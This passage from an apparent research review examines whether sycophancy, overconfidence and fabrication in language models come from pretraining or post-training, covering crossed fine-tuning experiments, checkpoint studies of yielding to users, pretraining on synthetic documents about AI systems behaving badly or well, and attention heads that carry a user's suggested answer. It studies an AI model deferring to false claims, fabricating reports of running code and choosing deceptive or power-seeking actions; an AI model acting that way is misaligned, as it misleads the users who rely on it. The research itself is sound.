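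One recipe for training models on mathematics worked on one base model but not on others. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable graders, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. The review lists three competing explanations: the training algorithm amplifies a habit of reasoning in code that Qwen already had, Qwen had seen the benchmark's problems in pretraining, or stronger models benefit more.

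Part of the gain may also come from how the base model was tested. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowered the Qwen base model's scores, so its measured accuracy before training was probably too low. The instruction-tuned version gained little from random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ruled out another possible explanation, that the models learned from different responses. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and their gains still differed. Something in the checkpoint itself must have affected what it learned. These results don't concern overclaiming, but they show that a reward's effect on one model can be a poor guide to its effect on another.

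### Crossing two bases with two instruction sets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky ran this kind of crossed experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Their base models were OLMo-7B, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and T5-11B, an older Google model. They fine-tuned each one separately on Tulu 2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that they cut to 350,000 examples to match Tulu 2 in size. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 models.

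They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. For each bias, they compared a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt containing something that tends to bias people. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what level of allocation it would choose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the model's score for that bias, and its 32 scores form a profile.

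Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score to test whether the profiles group by base model or by instruction data. The score compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight groups that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

| Grouping | 32 bias scores | About 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
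| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base model was significantly better than chance on the 32 bias scores, but grouping them by instruction data wasn't. Both groupings were significantly better than chance on the more detailed scenario scores. The researchers found the same pattern in models that others had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and concluded that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

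But the biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. One of them, belief bias, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score for this bias went from −0.03 as a base model to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction sets, most of the T5 models still had positive scores and most of the OLMo models negative ones. The base model therefore seems to have determined the direction in which fine-tuning pushed the scores, even though it showed almost no bias itself. With only a before-and-after comparison, both changes would have been classified as installed. "Inherited" here means that the base model was ready to develop a behavior, which is a weaker claim than that it already behaved that way.

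The result is limited evidence about overconfidence, sycophancy and fabrication, because the experiment measured none of them and the cognitive biases it did measure may have different causes. The models also clustered only weakly by base model. Models with different bases were on average only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base, so most of the variation between models came from something else. Random seeds accounted for some of it, since certain biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

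The crossed experiment also varied only the instruction data, and no model went through preference training or reinforcement learning, the stages where reward-based accounts place the cause. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They chose settings that recovered at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's gain on an exam benchmark, but keeping the base weights could still bias the result toward pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the "pretraining" effect includes those differences as well as the effect of the pretraining text.

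The instruction data made a visible difference among the OLMo models but hardly any among the T5 models. Its effect seems to depend on the model family, but the clustering scores can't measure that interaction.

### How much a model yields and where it yields

Huang and Cai combined a stage series with sibling models on a much larger scale, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Their main test used 240 short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They inserted a verdict as the assistant's reply, and then had the user state an opinion, raise a vague challenge or make a neutral remark. They ran every account with both verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so that abandoning a bad verdict counted as much as abandoning a good one.

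In most lineages, models already yielded to users before post-training. K2-Horizon, an open model, did so at the first checkpoint its developers published. Post-training then raised the average amount of yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others. Yielding is measured here as the probability that a model gives in to an opposing opinion, minus the same probability after a neutral remark. Across 29 lineages, post-training typically changed this difference by 0.11. For Olmo 3 7B, post-training for instruction following lowered it, while post-training for reasoning raised it. By this measure, the average amount of yielding is mostly inherited, though some of the base models had seen instruction data during pretraining.

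The questions on which a model yields most are a different matter. For every checkpoint, Huang and Cai recorded how much the user's opinion changed the log-odds of abandoning the verdict on each of the 240 accounts. They then used these values to predict the released model's values on accounts left out of the fitting. Some questions are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first made the prediction from the checkpoint's answers after a neutral remark or no remark at all, and then added its responses to pressure. The result is

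error reduction = 1 − (squared error with pressure responses ÷ squared error without them)

If the prediction's squared error is 100 without the pressure responses and 15 with them, the error reduction is 85%. The error reductions for the released Tülu 3 8B were as follows.

| Source of the pressure responses | Error reduction |
|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 44% |
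| Tülu 3 after DPO | 85% |
| Best sibling (Meta's assistant) | 19% |

A test with 240 factual claims, using the chat template and all 13 versions of the user's message, again gave 85% for the DPO checkpoint but only 6% for the best sibling. Across 29 lineages, the median error reduction from the base model was 3%. For the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of abandoning the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised the probability for Meta's assistant, which has the same base, only from 0.49 to 0.60.

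Suppose an auditor picks the 48 accounts, a fifth of the total, on which an earlier or related model yields most. For Tülu 3 70B, a list from its own DPO checkpoint contains about 43 of the 48 accounts on which the released model yields most. A list from a sibling model contains only about 24, though that is still more than the roughly 10 that random picking would find.

The 85% is not very surprising, because only RLVR separates Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint from the released model, so the two should behave alike. The low figures for the base and the sibling are more informative, but they have two possible explanations. Each recipe may produce its own pattern, or the pattern may depend partly on chance in a particular training run. Huang and Cai had no repeated runs of the same recipe with different seeds. If models from two such runs also yielded on different questions, less of the pattern could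 be attributed to the recipe.

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model without SFT, suggest that post-training doesn't always replace the base model's pattern. With plain role labels, the base model reduced the prediction error by 94% for the version trained on mathematics and by 33% for the one trained to follow instructions. SFT may overwrite the pattern, or these runs may have changed the model less overall. The study can't separate these explanations because the data, the objective and the length of training all differ.

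### Reconciling the two studies

Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining shapes biases more than fine-tuning does, while Huang and Cai found that post-training determines where a model yields. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies compared different models. Huang and Cai compared post-training routes from a single base model, so they can't tell how much a different base would have mattered. Itzhak and colleagues changed the base but did not run preference training, the stage where much of the Tülu 3 pattern formed.

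Itzhak and colleagues compared models on 32 averages and then on about 6,000 separate scenarios. A model's average score for anchoring is more like its average rate of yielding than like the list of questions on which it yields. With the separate scenarios, the base model's lead over the instruction data in silhouette score shrank from 0.076 to 0.032. This is consistent with pretraining having more influence on a model's broad tendencies and post-training having more on particular cases. The evidence is only suggestive, because silhouette scores from data with such different numbers of dimensions aren't strictly comparable.

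### Crossing the preference stage

Blank and colleagues' study of sycophancy covers three of the four combinations of two starting models and two sets of preference pairs. They trained both Olmo 3 and the SFT version of Tülu 3 on Olmo 3's preference pairs. Capitulation more than doubled in Tülu 3, as it had in Olmo 3, whereas Tülu 3's original pairs had lowered it. The same data therefore had a similar effect on both models, and different data had opposite effects on Tülu 3, which suggests that the change came from the preference-training recipe rather than the starting model. The missing combination is Olmo 3 trained on Tülu 3's pairs. Even with that result, a difference between the starting models wouldn't show whether pretraining or SFT was responsible, because the models differ in the data used for both.

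Reward models trained on the same preference data can still create different incentives. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that the choice of language model affects the scores. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models' own token probabilities differed in the same way.

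The gap narrowed with more preference data, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, a reward model built from Qwen still differed from the other two. The tests covered words about values, so it's unclear whether a base model's tendency toward agreement or confidence would carry over in the same way.

If a reward model inherits tendencies from the base model it is built from, a crossed experiment could mislead when each base is trained with a reward model built from that same base. The base would then affect both terms of the log-odds formula, the starting tendency and the incentive, and researchers would either attribute the inherited incentive to the post-training recipe or miss it. They can avoid this by using one reward model for every base, or by varying the reward model's base independently as a third factor.

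### Changing the pretraining text

Only a change to the pretraining data can show which text a base model's tendency came from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that differed in what it said about AI systems. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with repeats of other text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

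They then asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving an AI assistant. The topics included sycophancy, deception and power seeking. The questions were split into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
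| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about good behavior. Since the post-training was identical, the difference must have come from pretraining, apart from any chance variation between the runs.

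The version with documents about bad behavior did worst on the covered questions as a base model, but after post-training it did better than the version with ordinary text. The ranking of the base models therefore didn't predict the ranking of the assistants, as happens when pretraining and post-training interact. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behavior may make a model easier to train out of it.

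The filtered version is the most useful for tracing where a behavior comes from. If the behavior declines after removing text that ordinary corpora contain, that is evidence that the text was contributing to it in practice. Adding documents shows only what such text could do if there were enough of it.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a way to study overclaiming. Its single score covers many kinds of misconduct, so the effect on sycophancy alone is unknown. Choosing an action in a described scenario also differs from giving in to a user during a conversation. The post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and more relevant data might have removed more of the difference. Each version had only one training run.

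Each run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, so few groups could do many repeats. But Tice and colleagues also got much of the effect with less compute by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents about good behavior. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that had such documents throughout. If compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the extra pretraining takes only about 36 GPU-hours.

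*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that takes little compute. Researchers choose test questions on which a model shows a behavior, find the documents in one batch of pretraining data that might have taught that behavior, and edit them. They then go back to the checkpoint saved just before that batch, train on the edited version, and compare the result with the checkpoint that originally came next. To test capitulation, they could find forum threads in which someone drops a correct claim after a bare "you're wrong", and rewrite the threads so that the person keeps the claim.

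If editing a batch of training documents changes the behavior, the edited feature was at least one of its causes. If nothing changes, the researchers may have edited the wrong documents. Nadkarni and colleagues tested the method on factual knowledge and gender bias, and found that the usual ways of identifying relevant documents didn't fully account for either. Editing a single batch also can't reveal a tendency that builds up slowly over trillions of tokens, and later training may undo the change.

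### A study of all three behaviors

A study could test all four accounts for each behavior by varying the pretraining text, demonstrations and rewards in a crossed design. It could use models of about 7 billion parameters and a corpus collected before ChatGPT's release, so that no base model learned from ChatGPT transcripts.

Researchers would prepare two versions of the pretraining corpus. A classifier would find passages in which people state guesses without hedging, drop a correct claim after an objection that gives no reason, or claim to have read or done something that the rest of the text contradicts. In one version, a language model would rewrite these passages so that the people hedge, keep their claims or admit the truth. In the control version, the same model would paraphrase the passages without changing those features, so that both corpora contained equal amounts of machine-written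 prose. The models being tested would have to train on these corpora from the start of pretraining, since a later change couldn't undo what they had already learned. Two seeds per version would take four runs, or about 80,000 GPU-hours at the rate that Tice and colleagues report.

Each of the four base models would go through supervised fine-tuning on two sets of demonstrations that answer the same questions. The first set would give the true answer to every question, and the second would replace that answer with "I don't know" wherever none of the base models had learned the fact.

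**Rewards.** Each SFT model would then go through reinforcement learning with four different rewards, all with the form

reward = (1 if right) − *c* × (1 if wrong) + *b* × (1 if the answer agrees with the user's view)

where the error penalty *c* is 0 or 1, the agreement bonus *b* is 0 or 0.5, and an abstention earns 0. Suppose the model's own answer has probability *p* of being right and the user's has probability *q*. With the bonus but no penalty, agreeing pays better whenever *p* − *q* is below 0.5. With both, agreeing beats giving its own answer only when the difference is below 0.25, so the penalty should weaken the effect of the bonus. An automatic check would compute these rewards, which avoids the problem of a reward model with biases from its own base.

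Running each combination of base and demonstrations with two seeds gives 16 SFT models, and the four rewards turn these into 64 finished models.

**Measurements.** The researchers would test every base model, SFT checkpoint and finished model in the same formats, after confirming that it could follow them.

- *Overconfidence* would be average confidence minus accuracy on 2,000 factual questions. One measure of confidence would come from agreement among 50 sampled answers grouped by meaning, and another from the percentage that the model states.
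- *Sycophancy* would be the increase in the log-odds of dropping an inserted correct answer, compared with a neutral remark. The user would object vaguely in one condition and name a wrong answer in another. A separate test would put the user's claim in the original question and measure the model's lead and the claim's push separately, as Yao and colleagues did.
- *Fabrication* would be the share of definite answers to 2,000 questions about people and papers that don't exist, together with the share of false reports when a user asks the model to run code and it has no tool for doing so.

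The researchers would analyze the three behaviors separately and state their predictions in advance.

| Result in the finished models | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pretraining text lowers the behavior under every recipe | Pretraining as a source |
| Demonstrations with "I don't know" lower it under all four rewards | Demonstrations as a source |
| The agreement bonus raises it on every base | Preference rewards as a source |
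| Removing the error penalty raises it on every base | Scoring rules as a source |
| A reward raises it only in models with the control text | A reward that amplifies something from pretraining |

More than one of these results could hold for the same behavior. The agreement bonus might also increase overconfidence on questions where the user expresses no view, which would show that rewarding one kind of overclaiming can increase another.

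With 2,000 questions, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about one percentage point, but repeated runs will probably differ by more than that. The researchers should therefore compare each effect with the spread between seeds. Estimating the pretraining effect involves comparing only two runs with two others, so only a large difference would be convincing. Before running the full experiment, they could continue training one finished base model on a billion tokens of rewritten or control text, and check whether the measurements detect any difference after post-training.

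## Whether the internal machinery exists before post-training

Crossed experiments compare the behavior of different models. Researchers can also look inside an assistant for the parts that make it agree with users and check whether its base model already had them.

### Reading a signal and testing whether the model uses it

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction, such as the one Yang and colleagues used to score training data, is a pattern across those numbers. An attention head is a small component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Finding the heads for a behavior means finding the few that affect it most.

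Researchers read a signal by checking whether the model's activations predict what it will do. A good prediction shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, ablation sets an attention head's output to zero, and patching replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt. If the answer changes, that part of the network can affect it.

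A signal that is easy to read from a model's activations may be useless for steering the model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which sycophancy could be read from several kinds of activation but steered only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding a direction to a 2-billion-parameter model made 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic, while subtracting it reversed 57.4% of its sycophantic ones. The first result shows that the direction can cause sycophancy, but the second is better evidence of how much the model's ordinary sycophancy depends on it.

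### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for sycophancy and three other traits in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to flatter someone, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and had the model write Alex's responses. They then used a judge model to keep only coherent responses that showed the trait.

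Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed sooner, since the method works only once a model can write coherently. Apertus 8B had them at its first published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The early directions still steered the finished assistants, though later ones generally had a stronger effect.

The directions also changed a lot during pretraining. In Olmo 3, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and random pairs score close to 0.

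Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these traits and only adjusts their strength. But a network that predicts novels and forum threads has to represent flatterers whether or not it later flatters anyone itself. The direction's steering effect also fell during DPO, the stage at which Blank and colleagues found that the same model gave in to vague objections more often. How easily a direction steers a model is therefore a poor measure of how sycophantic the model is without steering. A better test would be to subtract the early direction from the assistant and see whether it abandons fewer correct answers.

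### The same heads before and after tuning

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, searched for the heads that carry a user's opinion to the answer. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B's assistant answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then patched one head at a time, using its output from the prompt without the opinion, and measured

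effect = (lead after patching − lead with the opinion) ÷ (lead without the opinion − lead with the opinion)

The lead is the correct answer's log-odds advantage over the user's answer. If the user's opinion cuts the lead from 3 to −2, and patching one head raises it to −1.4, the patch restores 0.6 of the 5 points lost, so that head's effect is 0.12.

Two groups of heads had large effects. Heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and patching four of them reduced sycophancy on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Heads in the later layers retrieved whichever answer the model was going to give, even when the user had no opinion.

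Chen and colleagues then compared the assistant with its base model.

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation of effects | Average effect, base | Average effect, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the stated answer | 7 | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Post-training therefore didn't build these heads from scratch. It seems to have strengthened the early ones, but the averages probably overstate the increase because they cover the ten heads that were strongest in the assistant, which favors heads whose effects grew. Across all the early heads, effects in the assistant rose only 1.33 times as steeply as those in the base model. Some of the increase may also come from the format, since the assistant was tested with its chat template and the base model with plain text.

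The base model's prompt had no user, because "I" and "you" have no settled meaning for a model without an assistant role. Instead, it included the statement "The answer is (B)." followed by a request for the answer. The shared heads therefore carry an answer stated in the text, which falls short of deference to a person. They also don't explain every kind of sycophancy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the assistant's ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user suggested an answer, and several of the others seemed to suppress the original answer. Chen and colleagues did not compare the assistant with the base model for that kind of objection.

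### Predicting an assistant's flips from its base model

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to a nearly opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested five base models and the assistants built from them on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a user's suggestion or a wrongly labeled example. Llama 3.1 8B's base model switched to the hinted answer 11 times, and its assistant switched about 5,950 times. In three other pairs, the base model switched 1% to 4% as often as the assistant. Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its assistant.

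Most base models switched answers too rarely to study, so Gupta and colleagues used the assistant's switches instead. They ran the base model on the same prompts and tested whether its activations separated the questions on which the assistant switched from those on which it didn't. The score is the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of questions, one from each group, so 0.5 is chance. The base activations scored 0.70 when the prompt contained a user's suggestion and 0.54 without it, the latter reflecting differences between the questions themselves. The gap was about 0.17 for suggestions but averaged only 0.03 for five other kinds of hint. The directions that separated the questions in the base models also barely resembled those in the assistants (cosines of 0.04 to 0.10). Gupta and colleagues concluded that post-training largely shapes this susceptibility.

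A base model could register a suggestion without acting on it, which would reconcile this result with the shared heads that Chen and colleagues found. But the prompt format probably matters more. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the assistants' prompts, and a later paper by three of them, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), found that this makes base models look more resistant to suggestion than they are. It compared the base model and the assistant in both formats. The table shows how often each model switched to the hinted answer on questions that both answered correctly without a hint.

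| Model | Chat format, base → assistant | Plain text, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% → 47.5% | 75.1% → 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% → 37.3% | 70.5% → 25.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% → 77.4% | 33.1% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9% → 14.5% | 50.8% → 19.3% |

In chat format, the Llama, Gemma and OLMo base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the Llama and Gemma base models switched more often than their assistant versions. The claim that base models barely yield is therefore true of most of these models in chat format but false in plain text, where Chen and colleagues found the shared heads. The format may also partly explain the earlier study's weak base signal.

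Huang and Cai also used the base model's activations to predict which questions a released model yields on. Adding them removed a further 7% of the prediction error for the Olmo 3 7B assistants and 18% for an assistant trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Activations from unrelated models also removed as much as 3% to 11%, so some of this information concerns the questions rather than what the assistant inherited from its base model.

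### Connecting old parts to the assistant's answers

If post-training caused sycophancy by changing the attention heads, undoing those changes should make an assistant give in less often. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this on the SFT version of Tülu 3 by replacing the weights that control what six of its heads attend to and output with those from the base model. On questions where Meta's Llama assistant had given in, Tülu 3 chose the hinted answer 81% to 82% of the time after the swap, compared with 80% before. Copying the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%, so swapping weights can change this behavior. The difference between the models must therefore lie mostly outside the weights swapped in those six heads.

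Very little training was enough to bring the heads into use. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading hints. In chat format, it then chose the hinted answer 86% to 94% of the time, at least as often as the SFT model trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples had nearly the same effect on this rate. Eight heads taken from Meta's assistant accounted for 54% to 73% of the new switches, whereas random sets accounted for at most 3%.

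This weakens one argument for the demonstration account. Deference can first appear at SFT even if the demonstrations contained no agreement. They may only have taught the model to answer questions in chat format, while it kept its earlier tendency to use answers stated in the text. In that case, the demonstrations would still trigger the deference, but removing flattering examples wouldn't prevent it.

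Later training did strengthen the effect. Hints had more influence at the end of reinforcement learning than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. In Tülu 3 8B, for example, mild hints raised the probability of the hinted answer by 7.5 points more than before. The researchers then swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The swap moved the influence of user suggestions on each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level, so much of the increase came from how those layers attend to the prompt.

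The account is much weaker outside multiple-choice questions. On open trivia questions, patching the same heads reversed only 16% of the switches in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the machinery behind sycophancy in open-ended answers could still come from post-training.

### Machinery for reading context

Attention heads that carry a stated answer forward are useful when the answer is right. Someone who reads "The capital is Canberra" should use it to answer a later question about the capital, and a network trained to predict text should learn to do the same. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to a user's false claim is a failure of this general ability, in which the model gives the claim more weight than the evidence for it warrants.

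They identified a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and the models' other abilities stayed largely intact, but they became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found a similar trade-off when they reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to a user's suggestion by 90%. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions caused and 76% of the improvement that correct ones brought.

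The same link appears across released models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad report that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance was a failure to learn from correct answers. False claims also swayed the models about as much when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that this kind of deference doesn't depend on the user seeing it.

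Finding such machinery in a base model therefore can't show that the base model was inclined to please people. The assistant may inherit only the ability to use a claim, while post-training determines how much weight it gives a user's claim. Yao and colleagues' results fit this division, since post-training changed the strength of models' deference more than their ranking of speakers.

### Amplification or creation

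Several tests can help distinguish a part that post-training amplified from one that it created.

| Test | Result favoring amplification | Result favoring creation |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the part in the base model | The base model yields less | Its yielding doesn't change |
| Put the base model's version of the part into the assistant | The assistant still yields | It yields less |
| Follow the part through every checkpoint | The same part has a growing effect | It has no effect until one stage |
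| Train the base model on examples without agreement | Yielding appears and uses the old part | Yielding appears only after agreeable examples |

For hints in multiple-choice questions, the evidence mostly favors amplification. The second and fourth tests supported it in experiments by Gupta, Zhang and Jin. For the second test, they removed the hint's influence from one attention layer at a time. Removing it from the most effective layer eliminated about half of the yielding to hints in both base models (51%) and assistants (54%). The most effective layer was the same for the base model and its assistant in three of five pairs.

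Responses to vague objections are the best place to look for machinery that post-training might have created, because base models mostly resist these objections and the heads involved are largely different. Running the first test on those heads would show whether they do anything similar in a base model, such as lowering the probability of an answer after another speaker questions it.

### Confidence as a separate signal

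Base models also have an internal signal of confidence. In the activations of six base models and the six assistants made from them, Gupta, Zhang and Jin found a direction that separates questions the model answered with high confidence from those it answered with low confidence. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, who recovered calibrated probabilities from an assistant's activations.

Confidence and yielding seem to rely on partly different signals. A model's actual confidence predicted moderately well which correct answers it would abandon, scoring 0.69 where 0.5 is chance, but the confidence direction scored only 0.53. Steering along that direction had no consistent effect on yielding. Greater confidence went with less yielding in seven of the 13 usable settings and with more in the other six. In the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B, steering shifted confidence by up to 41 percentage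 points but yielding by at most 3. In the base model, however, a rise in confidence from 21 to 33 points at one layer lowered yielding from 70% to 55%.

De Marez and colleagues are concerned that making a model less confident would make it more deferential. Confidence and deference can change together, but in most of these settings changing confidence did not reliably change deference. Evidence about where one originates is therefore weak evidence about where the other does.
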